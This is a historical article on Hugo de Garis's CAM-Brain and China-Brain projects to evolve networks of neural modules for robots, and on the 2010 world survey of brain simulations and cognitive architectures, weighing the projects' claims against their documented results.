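# Hugo de Garis's China-Brain Project and the 2010 World Survey of Artificial Brain Projects

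## Who Hugo de Garis is and how he came to build an artificial brain in China

Hugo de Garis, born in Sydney in 1947, is a retired Australian artificial intelligence (AI) researcher. He spent most of his career trying to build what he called artificial brains, first in Japan, then in Belgium and the United States, and from 2006 to 2010 in China. His last attempt, the China-Brain Project at Xiamen University, was planned to run from 2008 to 2011 and use tens of thousands of small neural networks to control a walking robot. In 2010 he published a two-part survey of similar projects around the world with the American AI researcher Ben Goertzel and others. He argued that China could and should lead the field. China's state neuroscience programme of 2016 has the same English name but is a separate project.

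### Evolving a network on a chip

An artificial neural network is a set of simple units, called neurons after the cells of the brain, that pass signals to one another. *An artificial brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001) describes a version in which each neuron multiplies every incoming signal by a numerical weight, adds up the results, and sends out a signal if the sum exceeds a threshold. The network's output for a given input depends on its weights and connections, so building a useful network is largely a matter of finding good ones.

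A genetic algorithm is one way to search for them. It starts with a population of random strings of 0s and 1s, each encoding one candidate network. The program scores every candidate on the task, deletes the poor ones, copies the good ones, and flips a few bits at random in the copies. Most of these mutations do harm, but a few help, and the helpful ones accumulate over hundreds of generations.

The third ingredient is the field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a chip whose circuits a user can rewire by loading a string of bits into it. De Garis first heard of FPGAs in the summer of 1992, on a visit to George Mason University in Virginia. He reasoned that a genetic algorithm could treat such a string as one of its candidates and evolve circuits at electronic speed. He called this idea evolvable hardware.

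He had a practical reason to want the speed. For his 1991 doctorate from the University of Brussels, he had evolved separate networks to make a simulated four-legged creature called Lizzy walk, turn, peck at food and mate. De Garis (1996) recalls in *CAM-Brain: ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* that nearly every network he tried to evolve came out well, but each one he added slowed the simulation on his Macintosh, so the practical limit was about a dozen. He called the general method evolutionary engineering and acknowledged that, because an engineer can build a system this way without understanding how it works, the products tend to be black boxes and the work "may not be good science".

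His idea of an artificial brain follows from Lizzy. *The China-Brain Project*, an October 2008 progress report by de Garis, Zhou and colleagues, defines such a brain as a "network of (evolved neural) networks". Each small network is a module with one simple job, such as recognising a particular face or lifting a robot's arm. People whom de Garis called brain architects choose which modules to evolve and how to connect them. The report compares this to the "society of mind" of Marvin Minsky, the American AI pioneer who thought intelligence came from many agents working together, none of them intelligent alone.

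This is a much looser notion than the everyday word suggests, since the modules need not behave like brain tissue. They must form a working network, however, so neither a single evolved module nor a machine with room for thousands of modules that nobody has yet evolved is an artificial brain in de Garis's sense.

### CAM-Brain: a billion neurons by 2001

De Garis began the CAM-Brain Project in 1993 at ATR, a telecommunications research institute in the Kyoto area. Its stated aim was to build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001, at a time when most neural networks had tens or hundreds. CAM stands for cellular automata machine. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which changes state at every clock tick according to its own state and its neighbours' states. De Garis wrote rules that made trails of cells grow through the grid, fork, and form connections where they collided.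 The trails served as the wiring of a neural network, and the genetic algorithm evolved the sequence of growth instructions.

By December 1995 de Garis had a two-dimensional version that took 11,000 hand-written rules. It could evolve circuits that produced a sine wave or measured the velocity of a line moving across an array of detectors. He expected the three-dimensional version to need about 150,000 rules, and thought the breakthrough was at most a few years away, possibly less than a year.

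The three-dimensional rules eventually numbered more than 60,000, far too many to build into electronics, so de Garis and his collaborators switched to a much cruder model. Each neuron is a single cell in a cube of 24 by 24 by 24 cells, and every signal is one bit. Each cell carries six bits, one per face, which steer the growth of outgoing fibres (axons) and incoming ones (dendrites). A signal crosses from one neuron to another where an axon meets a dendrite, and it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's counter by 1. The neuron fires when its counter passes a threshold, usually 2.

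Michael Korkin's company Genobyte, in Colorado, designed and built a computer called the CAM-Brain Machine to run this model on 72 FPGAs. The machine was to evolve a module in about a second, store it in memory, and repeat this up to 64,000 times. It would then switch to a second mode and update all the stored modules fast enough to control a robot as it moved. The robot was to be a life-sized kitten with about 23 motors, called Robokoneko or Robokitty. De Garis wanted it partly to silence sceptics. He told Bashor (1999), in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*, that he would count the project a success if the kitten could entertain an ordinary person for thirty minutes.

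The project fell behind schedule and its target shrank. In *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, a 1997 talk abstract, de Garis still expected to reach a billion neurons on time. He also expected to have the machine, the kitten's body and a design for a 10,000-module brain by the end of that year. By January 1999 the plan was for 40 million neurons in up to 32,000 modules, with the machine expected in two months and the kitten in a couple of years. Another 1999 abstract, from the Krasnow Institute at George Mason University, refers to the billion neurons as the "original aim". ATR took delivery of its machine in May 1999. Around the turn of 2000, de Garis wrote in Times Higher Education of 75 million neurons in 64,000 modules, and had moved the billion-neuron target to a second-generation machine. In his article with Korkin, the kitten was still about two years away.

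The figure of 75 million is the number of neurons the machine could hold, roughly 1,200 for each of 64,000 modules. Somebody had to devise a task and a scoring rule for every module. De Garis and Korkin allowed half an hour for each, or 32,000 hours in total, and estimated that a team of 16 would need two years. Nothing suggests that such a team ever did the job. *Guinness World Records* nevertheless listed the machine in 2001 as the world's most complex artificial brain, as a magazine report, *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, noted at the time.

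By then de Garis had left Japan. He told Goertzel, who profiled him in *Hugo de Garis*, that he could no longer bear what he saw as the country's conformity and hostility to criticism. Goertzel judged that the brain-building project was only half done at that point. In February 2000 de Garis moved to Starlab, a private research laboratory in Brussels, which bought its own CAM-Brain Machine for half a million dollars.

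De Garis told the rest of the story in 2002, in a bitter note that the writer Damien Broderick passed on to a mailing list (Broderick (2002), in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*). The machine arrived in the summer of 2000 and kept tripping the power in Starlab's old building, which also lacked adequate air-conditioning. It worked once the laboratory had moved, but Starlab had not paid the full price, and the hardware's designer switched it off over the internet. De Garis hoped that a loan would settle the bill, but Starlab went bankrupt in June 2001. Of the four machines that existed, one was in Japan, two were in Europe and one was still with the designer. De Garis supposed that most of them were unused.

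De Garis wrote that he saw the Starlab machine working for "about a month", and that it did evolve modules in a few seconds. He was a party to the quarrel, so his account of who was to blame deserves some caution, but he had no reason to understate how long his own machine had worked. The experimental papers fit his account. *Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (de Garis, de Penning and colleagues, 2001) and *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)* (de Garis, Buller and colleagues, 2001) both concern the evolution of modules of some 1,000 neurons each. Both present their results as among the first from the hardware itself, where earlier work had relied on software simulations.

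Korkin showed a visitor a simulated kitten that walked and jumped on his laptop, and the magazine report credited its movements to the machine's neural networks. But de Garis and Korkin wrote in their own article that they evolved the kitten's motions in commercial simulation software and planned to use the results as targets for the machine's modules. CAM-Brain ended with a fast device for evolving single modules, which worked at least for a while. There is no sign that the project produced an artificial brain by de Garis's own definition, or a physical kitten controlled by one.

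### Utah, Wuhan and Xiamen

De Garis was an associate professor at Utah State University from 2001 to 2006. His experience at Starlab had taught him never again to depend on an outside hardware designer, so he and his assistants learned to program FPGAs themselves. In 2002 his group was working on quantum algorithms that, he argued, could score every possible network at once and so make evolution unnecessary. He predicted that quantum computing would "largely kill off" evolutionary computation. In 2008, however, he was again evolving networks on ordinary FPGA boards.

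De Garis held an adjunct post at Wuhan University around 2000, before he moved to China. In an article, he and Korkin wrote that they expected a successful first brain to be followed by national programmes, including a Chinese "C-Brain Project". Transhumanism Wiki's *Hugo de Garis*, not a strong source, says he started full-time at Wuhan's international school of software in May 2006. He taught pure mathematics, theoretical physics and computer science there. The following month he joined the advisory board of Novamente, the AI company of Goertzel, who later became a co-author and a member of the Chinese project.

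In 2008, de Garis announced a four-year grant of 3 million RMB, about $436,000, for an artificial brain of roughly 15,000 modules. The equipment he had in mind cost far less than the half-million-dollar machine in Brussels: $1,500 for an FPGA board, $1,000 for a robot and $500 for a PC.

By October of that year, the project was about six months old and based in the Artificial Brain Lab at Xiamen University, in Fujian province. Its stated scale had grown, and de Garis and his colleagues now gave the budget as 10.5 million RMB (about $1.5 million at the same rate) and the target as 10,000 to 50,000 modules. About 20 people, 8 of them professors, worked in teams for vision, the robot, FPGA hardware, supercomputing, language and consciousness. The dean of the school, Zhou Changle, led the consciousness team and liked to call the project the "Conscious Robot Project". The province supported the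 laboratory under its "key lab" scheme, and the group hoped for the national equivalent within three years.

It is unclear whether the 10.5 million includes the original 3 million. An overlap is plausible because both sums were for China's first artificial brain and covered four years from 2008, but the October report does not mention the earlier grant. It is also not certain how much of the money arrived. *The China Brain Project and the future of industry*, a blog post from March 2009, relays a note from someone at a conference in Virginia that de Garis had "already received" the full 10.5 million. That account is second-hand, and it would be unusual for a four-year project to have its whole budget after one year. The note may only mean that the funders had approved the sum.

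In *Will China Build AGI First*, Goertzel (2009) describes spending four weeks in China in the summer of 2009, when he ran a summer school in de Garis's laboratory on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Fewer students came than he had hoped, and most were from Fujian. He missed much of the practical week because he was meeting university officials about future funding and showing them the laboratory's robot. He insisted that all his joint work with de Garis be open-source, and the university did not object.

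Throughout this time de Garis warned the public about where such work might lead. He predicted that by late in the century people would be able to build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than humans. He also predicted a war that would kill billions, between the "Cosmists", who wanted to build artilects, and the "Terrans", who feared that artilects would exterminate humanity. He made the same case while a professor at Xiamen, in an interview with Bayley titled *How AI kills with professor Hugo de Garis*. He nonetheless counted himself a Cosmist, and had told Goertzel "I feel I am part of the problem" when he was at Starlab.

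De Garis retired in late 2010, a year before the project was due to end. He had been vocal about his reasons for leaving Japan, but no comparable explanation for his retirement in China has surfaced. Danaylov (2012), in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, reports only that he had since devoted himself to advanced mathematics and physics and was posting his lectures on YouTube. He was about 63 when he retired, and ordinary retirement is as good a guess as trouble with the project. Robotics work at Xiamen continued after he left. In March 2011 Goertzel, in *Transhumanisten Interview*, said that he was spending part of the year there helping to supervise research students in the intelligent robotics laboratory, though he mentioned neither de Garis nor an artificial brain. *The China Brain Project*, a book chapter by de Garis, Chen and Goertzel published the same year, still gave the project's dates as 2008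 to 2011.

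## How the China-Brain Project was designed and what its tests showed

In their October 2008 progress report, de Garis and colleagues described how they planned to evolve and connect tens of thousands of modules, and gave the results of their first tests.

### Evolving a single module

To make the robot recognise a particular person, a brain architect would collect photographs of that person as positive examples and photographs of other people as negative ones. A good module outputs a strong positive signal for the first group and a strong negative signal for the second.

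The team reduced its photographs to 60 by 60 pixels. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so one picture comes to 60 × 60 × 3 = 10,800 numbers, and the network needs an input neuron for each. De Garis had always used fully connected networks, in which every neuron links to every other. With 10,800 neurons, such a network has 10,800 × 10,800 links, or about 117 million. A genetic algorithm also has to keep a population of candidate networks in memory. Even at one byte per link, 100 candidates would fill almost 12 gigabytes, several times the memory of an ordinary PC in 2008.

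The team therefore designed Parcone ("partially connected neural evolutionary"), a model in which each neuron has links to only some of the others. Because some links are left out, the program must keep a list of the links each neuron has. It stores each list in a hash table, a data structure that converts a key into a position in memory, so that it can find an entry without searching through all of them. The key is the identification number of the neuron at the other end of the link. Each entry holds that number, the link's weight as a string of bits, and the same weight as a decimal number for calculating signals.

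The genetic algorithm then scores the candidate networks on the photographs. Its mutations flip bits in the weights and add or cut links, so the wiring evolves along with the weights. The user sets the number of neurons, bits per weight, population size and mutation rates. The team adjusted all of these by trial and error until evolution ran as fast as possible.

The project team wanted to evolve each detector in about a second so that the robot could learn as it went along. If every stored detector gave a negative signal for an object, the system would treat the object as new and immediately evolve a detector for it.

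### Connecting the modules

Once a module works, the team loads it into a PC or a cluster of PCs, and a brain architect decides where its signals go. The architect might connect the output of module M2849 to the second input of module M9361. Software called the Inter Module Signaling Interface (IMSI) stores these links in look-up tables. To run the brain, IMSI goes through the modules one at a time, looks up the signals arriving at each, calculates the module's output and passes it on. It has to get through the entire brain 25 times a second to keep up with the robot.

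To see how large a brain a PC could handle, the team filled dummy modules with about 1,000 arbitrary weights each and timed the calculation. A PC could handle tens of thousands of modules, depending on the machine. Calculating every weight in 10,000 modules 25 times a second takes 10,000 × 1,000 × 25, or 250 million, weight calculations a second.

The weak point in this estimate is the figure of 1,000 links per module. A pixel value can affect a module's output only if its input neuron has at least one outgoing link. A module with 1,000 links must therefore leave at least 9,800 of the 10,800 numbers in a picture unused, although the project chose Parcone to take in whole images. Using every number would require at least 10,800 links, and a good detector may well need more. If 3,000 of the 10,000 modules were image detectors with 10,800 links each and the rest had 1,000 each, the load would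 be close to a billion calculations a second, four times the original estimate.

The team had a cluster of 10 to 20 PCs, which could probably have handled that. But the timing test used meaningless weights, so it could only show how fast signals would pass through a brain of a given size, not whether the brain would do anything useful.

Staff time probably limited the project more than computing time did. Evolving 10,000 modules at one second each would take less than three hours, but somebody has to collect examples for each module and decide what to connect it to. De Garis and Korkin had allowed half an hour per module for CAM-Brain. At that rate, the work would take 5,000 hours, or 250 hours for each of 20 people. That is feasible on paper, but half an hour is optimistic for gathering pictures of a new object from many angles, and it includes no time for working out why 50 connected modules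 don't work together as intended. De Garis and colleagues expected each large increase in size to bring new problems for the architects to solve.

### The image-recognition tests

The first test used five photographs of each of six people, taken from different angles. To evolve a detector for one person, the team used three pictures of that person as positive examples and three pictures each of two other people as negative ones. The detector also gave a strong positive signal for the person's other two pictures, which had not been used in the evolution, and de Garis and colleagues concluded that it "generalized well".

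Two unseen pictures per person is a very small test. With 10,800 inputs and only nine training pictures, a detector could separate the two groups in many ways, some unrelated to faces, perhaps by the colour of a shirt or the light on a wall. For a better check, the team already had 19 more pictures of the wrong people for each detector, including 15 of people absent from its training, but De Garis and colleagues do not report its response to any of them.

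They then evolved detectors for shoes, mobile phones and other objects, using software that let the user pick positive and negative images from a menu. Shoe detectors gave a negative signal for faces in about 95% of cases, and face detectors did the same for shoes. They do not report how many images and detectors this figure is based on, or how often a shoe detector responded to shoes it had not seen before. The second omission matters more, because a detector that gave a negative signal for everything would score 100% on the test they do report.

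The tests also had no baseline. A simple program that compared average colours might separate faces from shoes quite well, and without its score it is hard to tell how much evolution had achieved. Telling shoes from sandals, or one face from another in the same light, would have been a harder test.

Even if the 95% figure is accurate, it falls short of what the planned brain required. With 1,000 detectors, a 5% error rate means about 50 false alarms for every object the robot sees. These errors would also disrupt the scheme for learning new objects, which depends on every stored detector giving a negative signal. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the detectors do so drops below one half with 14 detectors and to about 0.6% with 100. Real errors would probably overlap, and an architect could add modules that compare the detectors and pick the strongest signal, so these calculations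 don't prove that the design must fail, but they do show how far a detector that can tell shoes from faces is from a brain with thousands of detectors.

The group's later tests were better. In *GPU based Partially Connected Neural Evolutionary network and its application*, Chen, Shi and De Garis (2010) evolved a network to distinguish men from women in photographs. They used 530 photographs from the standard Color FERET collection, half of each sex, including faces turned up to 40 degrees to either side. The network was right 90.84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No whole number of correct answers out of 530 gives 90.84%, so the figure is probably for a subset of the photographs or an average over several runs.

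In *CuParcone A High-Performance Evolvable Neural Network Model* (2010), Chen, Gao and de Garis judge the accuracy on this task to be comparable to the published results of other methods, which seems fair. A fully connected network called SEXNET scored 91.8% around 1990, but on only 90 photographs, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Parcone could do a real task about as well as existing techniques, but there is no sign that it could outperform them.

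Work on the model continued after de Garis retired. Wen, Pan and colleagues (2012), in *Graphic Processing Unit-Accelerated Neural Network Model for Biological Species Recognition*, tested it on pictures of eight species and got 84.6% right. Pan had been a member of the China-Brain team in 2008. They considered the result "acceptable" next to a method that first extracts selected features from each image, which suggests that their model did not do better. A network that recognises species is still only one module of an artificial brain.

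### Changes of plan

The target number of modules grew during 2008, and so did the price of the robot. De Garis had first budgeted $1,000 for one, but by October the team had chosen the NAO, which cost about $20,000. Made by the French company Aldebaran, the NAO was a two-legged robot 58 centimetres tall that could walk, talk, listen and grip things with a thumb and two fingers. It had recently replaced Sony's robot dog as the standard machine in RoboCup, an international robotics competition. The team intended to build a more sophisticated robot later, with two eyes and touch sensors.

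The NAO came with Aldebaran's motion software, Choregraphe, which sends each of the robot's 25 motors a series of angles over time. The team had meant to evolve modules for this job, but gave up the idea once they saw how well Choregraphe worked, as de Garis and colleagues explain in their 2011 chapter. The decision was sensible but a large concession, because evolved movement had been the main achievement of de Garis's doctoral work and the purpose of the robot kitten in Japan. In China the evolved modules would only recognise things and make decisions, and a person would write the movements in Choregraphe.

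The brain thus became a hybrid of evolved networks, Choregraphe routines and ordinary program code. Some of the evolved modules would choose between movements based on what the robot detected around it and on internal states such as "boredom" or "hunger" (a low battery).

This change also weakened the project's own test of success. The team hoped that a casual observer of the finished robot would feel that it "has a brain behind it". But an observer sees mostly movement, and the movement now came from commercial software, so a lively NAO could give that impression with very few or no evolved modules.

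The team also changed its hardware. In 2008 it was trying to put a compressed version of Parcone onto three FPGA boards. If these proved too slow, the fallback was a mixed system, with analogue circuits to carry the neural signals and digital circuits to control the evolution. The team ended up using neither and turned to graphics processors. These chips are designed to draw images by doing many simple calculations at the same time, which also suits scoring a large population of networks.

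Chen and colleagues found that Parcone ran 323 times faster on an Nvidia Tesla graphics processor than on a single-processor server, with no loss of accuracy. De Garis had claimed a 50-fold speedup over an ordinary PC for the FPGA board in his first plan. The two comparisons involve different programs and computers, but the gap is large enough to explain the switch to graphics processors, which are also much easier to program than FPGAs.

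De Garis and colleagues reported in their 2011 chapter that evolving a module took a few seconds. By this account, the project had not quite met its goal of one second. If a module takes three seconds on a processor 323 times faster than the server, the server would need about 16 minutes. At three seconds each, 10,000 modules would take a little over eight hours on the faster processor, so evolution speed, which had occupied de Garis since 1992, was no longer the obstacle.

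### Goals and results

Under the schedule in the October 2008 report, the team would write IMSI in November and use it to build a first "micro-brain" of a dozen or so modules. In the second year they would build brains of 10, 20, 50 and then 100 modules, with regular demonstrations, and by the end of 2011 there would be tens of thousands of modules. No account of a working micro-brain of any size has surfaced. In the introduction to the 2011 chapter, de Garis and colleagues describe how IMSI is supposed to work, but they still write about the complete brain in the future tense, saying it "will eventually contain" thousands of pattern recognisers and hundreds of decision modules.

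The team may have run a small network of modules in the laboratory without publishing the result. But de Garis readily publicized his work, and he would probably have reported a brain of even 50 modules, since it would have been the best evidence yet for his approach.

The language component, due by March 2009, was to let the robot obey commands such as "Pick up the pencil on the table" and answer simple questions, such as where a certain professor was. The closest documented result is for a character in a virtual world. *Embodied NLP*, by Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues, describes a program that let such a character hold simple conversations in English about its surroundings and use what it perceived there to work out what a word like "it" referred to. Ruiting Lian, a co-author, belonged to the Xiamen laboratory. The program ran on OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AI software, and was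 not built from evolved Parcone modules.

The self-awareness component was even less developed. In October 2008 it was "still under consideration", and the team hoped to clarify its aims and begin work on it by March 2009. No design or test of it has been found.

Goertzel showed the robot to university officials in the summer of 2009 and linked to videos of it on his blog, but he did not write what was controlling it. OpenCog was prominent in the laboratory at the time. The summer school spent its practical week on OpenCog, which ran a virtual pet there, while the lectures covered de Garis's own approach fairly briefly. Goertzel organised the school, so this emphasis may only reflect his interests.

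*Coding an OpenCog implication for the robot to carry out a command* (2009), a message from that August, suggests how a robot demonstration could work without an evolved brain. In it, the programmer Samir Araújo explained to a colleague, Troy Huang, how to make a robot "do tai chi" when told to. The rule he proposed would check whether the robot's owner had said "do tai chi" and, if so, start a stored tai chi routine. Araújo added that a real version would also have to check which sentence was the latest and who had said it. In a follow-up, he wrote that he did not know whether Huang had got OpenCog to control the robot yet.

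The messages do not mention Xiamen, so they don't establish what software ran on the laboratory's NAO. OpenCog seems to have controlled a NAO in a Chinese laboratory, most likely Xiamen's. In a related design for the NAO, OpenCog would choose the robot's actions, and evolved modules would convert sensor readings into symbols and symbols into movements. The 2009 demonstrations are therefore weak evidence for an artificial brain in de Garis's sense. They show that the laboratory had a working robot, but much of what it did may have come from Choregraphe and hand-written rules.

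De Garis's planned book, *Artificial Brains*, might have filled some of these gaps. It was to explain how he was building China's first artificial brain, with chapters on a library of single modules, on combining modules and on the robot's brain. He was still writing it for the publisher World Scientific when Danaylov interviewed him in 2012, and it has not appeared. The booksellers Lehmanns and Blackwell's both list it as unavailable, with a publication date of 30 August 2027. Another listing gave the date as 30 August 2025, so this is probably a placeholder that is postponed each time it passes. The publisher still describes de Garis as building the brain, although he retired 16 years ago.

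The project demonstrably produced a faster way to evolve single modules and a few tests of what they could recognise, much as CAM-Brain had done a decade earlier. Gradient descent, which calculates how to change each weight to reduce the network's error, has since become the standard way to train networks, including the leading image recognisers and language models of 2026. Evolution has kept a smaller role. In 2025, researchers used it to fine-tune language models with billions of weights, after gradient descent had already trained them.

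## The 2010 world survey of artificial brain projects

In December 2010, around the time de Garis retired, the journal *Neurocomputing* published a special issue on artificial brains. *Neurocomputing, Volume 74* (2010), an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists de Garis and Goertzel as the guest editors. Their two-part, 47-page survey of the field directly follows their editorial.

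*A world survey of artificial brain projects, Part I* (de Garis, Chen and colleagues, 2010) compares large-scale brain simulations (computer models of many neurons and their connections, meant to reproduce the activity of brain tissue). *Part II* (Goertzel, Lian and colleagues, 2010) reviews biologically inspired cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole thinking system whose parts are modeled on the brain's functions rather than its individual neurons.

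The survey's title uses "artificial brain" much more broadly than de Garis did in his own projects. A network of evolved modules fits neither part well, because it does not imitate brain tissue and its architects choose the modules to suit a robot. The China-Brain Project is not among the work of seven researchers compared in Part I or the architectures named in the abstract of Part II.

### Simulations of brain tissue

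Part I covers the work of Henry Markram in Switzerland and of six researchers in the United States: Dharmendra Modha, Kwabena Boahen, Barry Horwitz, Gerald Edelman, Eugene Izhikevich and Marcel Just. These researchers meant quite different things by "simulation". Horwitz modelled brain regions to compare their activity with brain scans. Just's system, 4CAPS, has no individual neurons, and Wikipedia's *Cognitive architecture* lists it alongside systems that belong in Part II.

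Markram's Blue Brain Project, at the Swiss university EPFL in Lausanne, worked at the finest level of detail. Friedman's *Reverse Engineering the Brain* (2009) describes how his group recorded from many neurons at once and injected dye to find where they touched. The group also measured gene activity to learn which ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane, each neuron had. It used the data to reconstruct one cortical column, a vertical stack of six layers of neurons, from a two-week-old rat. Computer scientist Włodzisław Duch's list *Cognitive Architectures* gives the column's size as 10,000 neurons, and Wikipedia's *Artificial brain* mentions thirty million synapses, the connections between neurons. The program divides each neuron into many short segments and calculates the electrical state of each one.

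Modha's group at IBM treated each neuron as a single point that sends brief signals called spikes and whose synapses grow stronger or weaker with use. *Archives for 2009* (Modha, 2009) reports a series of simulations on ever larger supercomputers, from 40% of the size of a mouse's cortex in 2006 to the size of a cat's in 2009.

Boahen's group at Stanford built chips for Neurogrid, which represents each neuron's voltage as a physical voltage on a capacitor that sums the incoming currents. An ordinary computer has to recalculate each neuron's voltage at every time step. Friedman reports that the finished device would have 16 chips, cost $40,000 and use less than 10 watts. The electricity to simulate a million neurons on a supercomputer cost about $200,000 a month.

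Edelman and Izhikevich, in San Diego, modelled the cortex together with the thalamus, which relays signals to it. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) describes their million-neuron model as an early demonstration that a large population of simulated neurons can produce rhythms like those of living brains. Izhikevich also ran a simpler version at the size of a human brain. One second of activity took 50 days to compute, according to a summary on acamedia.info and *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018).

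| Project | Model neuron | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, rat column | Branching cell with detailed ion channels | 10,000 | 30 million | IBM Blue Gene/L | Disputed (see below) |
| IBM, rat scale (2007) | Single point | 58 million | 461 billion | Blue Gene/L, 32,768 processors | 10 times slower than life |
| IBM, cat scale (2009) | Single point | 1.62 billion | 8.61 trillion | Blue Gene/P, 147,456 processors | 83 to 1,000 times slower |
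| Neurogrid | Simplified cell in analogue circuits | 1.05 million | 6 billion | 16 custom chips | Real time |
| Izhikevich, human size | Simplified branching cell | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | Cluster of 27 processors | 4.3 million times slower |

Blue Brain's speed is uncertain. Markram told Friedman that his computer could just about run 50,000 complex neurons close to real time. In an article reposted as Innovation Toronto's *Sooner than you think*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski wrote that both Markram's and Modha's models ran much slower than that.

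Counting neurons is a poor way to rank these projects. Izhikevich's model had about 60 times as many neurons as IBM's largest, yet it ran on 27 processors. Even at one byte per synapse, its connections would have filled a petabyte (a million gigabytes), far more than such a cluster could hold, so the program presumably recalculated them as needed. The model also left out learning. Percentages can mislead too. Modha put the cat-scale model at 4.5% of the human cortex, which is roughly its share of the synapses, but it would be about 8% by the neuron counts in the same announcement.

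These figures don't measure what a model can do. Edelman's group came closest to de Garis's aim of controlling a robot, with a series of machines called Darwin. Darwin VII, which was about knee-high, rolled around picking up striped and spotted blocks. It could "taste" a block by measuring how well the block conducted electricity. Whenever a block conducted well, the robot's simulated brain strengthened its active connections, and in time the robot picked up only blocks with the pattern that went with good conductivity. The task is simple, but the China-Brain Project never reported a simulated nervous system learning to control a robot.

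### Markram's attack on the "cat brain"

Modha announced the cat-scale simulation in November 2009, and it won the Gordon Bell Prize for high-performance computing the next day. Within days Markram wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technical officer, calling the announcement a "hoax and a PR stunt" (copy posted online by jbenet, 2012). He objected that the model's point neurons had no branches or detailed ion channels, and said the model was not even close to an ant's brain in complexity. He also said the computing was not new. His own group had run tens of millions of point neurons as a benchmark before it bought its Blue Gene, and he thought several existing programs could handle a billion on a big enough machine.

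The charge that the computing was trivial looks weak. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), Ben Chandler of Boston University doubts that other simulators could have managed 147,000 processors, and he was impressed that IBM had spread the work across them with a deviation of only 0.3%. Chandler's department worked for IBM's competitors in the same military research programme, so he had no obvious reason to flatter Modha. The prize also recognises computing performance, not biological accuracy.

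Markram was right that IBM had not simulated a cat's brain, but Modha had not quite claimed that it had. According to IEEE Spectrum, he corrected every journalist who interviewed him, insisting on the term "cat-scale". He also wrote that the rat-scale simulation "does not sniff cheese", and warned that a film of activity spreading from an image of the IBM logo did not show the model learning the logo. He claimed only that signals spread through the simulated layers much as they do in animals, and that the model alternated between active and quiet periods. But the misunderstanding was easy to make, because the same announcement gave the long-term goal as "mammalian-scale intelligence".

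The harder question is how much detail a simulation needs. One argument for simple neurons is that they take less computation. Modha's mouse-scale run simulated 8 million point neurons at a tenth of real speed, equivalent to about 800,000 in real time. That is 16 times the number of complex neurons Markram said he could run on a computer of the same family, though the two machines may have differed in size. Simple neurons also suited IBM's goal of designing a low-power chip.

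Nobody knows which details matter, either. Jim Olds, a neuroscientist at George Mason University, told IEEE Spectrum that Markram had chosen the neuron as the basic unit, when it might be something smaller, such as the ion channel. More detail would not settle the question without a theory of what the brain computes. *Why build a virtual brain?* (Colombo, 2016), which cites both parts of the survey as reviews of the field, also argues that biological realism is not the main challenge for these simulations.

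Goertzel made a related criticism of Blue Brain in an interview with Dambrot (2011), *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*. He said that the simulated column's inputs and outputs had the same statistics as a real column's, but nobody had shown that it gave the same output as a real column for a given input. He compared this to a copy of his speech that had the right acoustic statistics but no meaning.

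He was less fair to IBM when he called its connections random. Modha wrote that much of the wiring followed a statistical map from a detailed study of the cat's cortex. Such a map specifies how often one type of cell connects to another but not which individual cells connect, so that wiring was random only within measured limits.

Some questions require Markram's level of detail. He wanted to study disorders such as Alzheimer's disease and autism, and a model without ion channels cannot predict the effect of a drug that blocks them. A point-neuron model may still be good enough to test a chip design. De Garis and colleagues were therefore right to separate the meanings of "simulation", because a claim to have simulated a brain is hard to judge without knowing what the model is for. Neither model was close to imitating an animal, and IEEE Spectrum reported that as of 2009 nobody had simulated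 even a fruit fly reacting to sugar water.

### Four kinds of cognitive architecture

Part II covers designs that start from the mind's functions, such as memory and attention, and arrange them in one system. It sorts these designs into four classes.

A symbolic architecture works with explicit facts and rules. ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson and others, stores a fact such as "3 + 4 = 7" as a symbolic record and a skill as a set of if-then rules. At each step it finds the rules that match the current situation, picks one and carries it out. Each step takes a set amount of time, so researchers can compare the program's predicted speed on a task with people's speed.

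In an emergentist architecture, such abilities are supposed to arise from many simple units that learn. DeSTIN, which survey co-author Itamar Arel developed, is a hierarchy of nodes. Each bottom node receives a small patch of an image and learns which patterns recur there. It passes a summary to a node above, which looks for patterns across several patches. The DeSTIN paper listed in dblp's *AAAI Fall Symposium 2009* (2009) calls it a "deep learning architecture", two or three years before that term became widely known.

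Developmental robotics tries to make robots learn as children do. In the European project IM-CLEVER, the robots were to explore objects without outside reward. Their program gave them an internal reward for finding something new or improving a skill, and they were to build later skills on earlier ones.

The survey's "central focus" is hybrid architectures, which combine these methods. CLARION, for example, mixes symbolic and sub-symbolic processing (Thorisson and Helgason, 2012, *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*). Its lower level consists of neural networks that learn by trial and error which actions work. When an action succeeds, the upper level can extract an explicit rule from it, then generalise or discard the rule as more results come in. Other hybrids in the survey are LIDA, which has many learning mechanisms; 4D/RCS, a design for unmanned ground vehicles; and Goertzel's OpenCog.

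The label "biologically inspired" is loose enough to include OpenCog, which stores different kinds of knowledge, such as facts and procedures, separately. Goertzel took this distinction from cognitive psychology. He told Dambrot that "my approach to AI is not based on neuroscience", because too little was known about the brain to guide a design. The label therefore covers any system whose parts correspond to functions that psychologists have identified in people, whatever the underlying mechanism.

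*A world survey of artificial brain projects, Part II* (2010) concludes that it was not yet possible to tell whether copying the brain's architecture would be enough to reproduce its function, even roughly. It adds that nobody could yet thoroughly connect these architectures with the simulations in Part I. The existing links were between parts of an architecture and brain regions with similar functions, and Goertzel and his co-authors expected these links to become richer as both fields matured.

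### The survey as evidence

The survey is a useful record of who was building what around 2010, but it does not measure performance. A common test would have been hard to devise, since a model of a rat's cortical column and a program that predicts human response times do not perform the same task. Even the sizes and speeds in Part I are mostly the projects' own figures. Readers therefore cannot tell from the survey which approach was ahead, or whether any of these systems was close to human ability.

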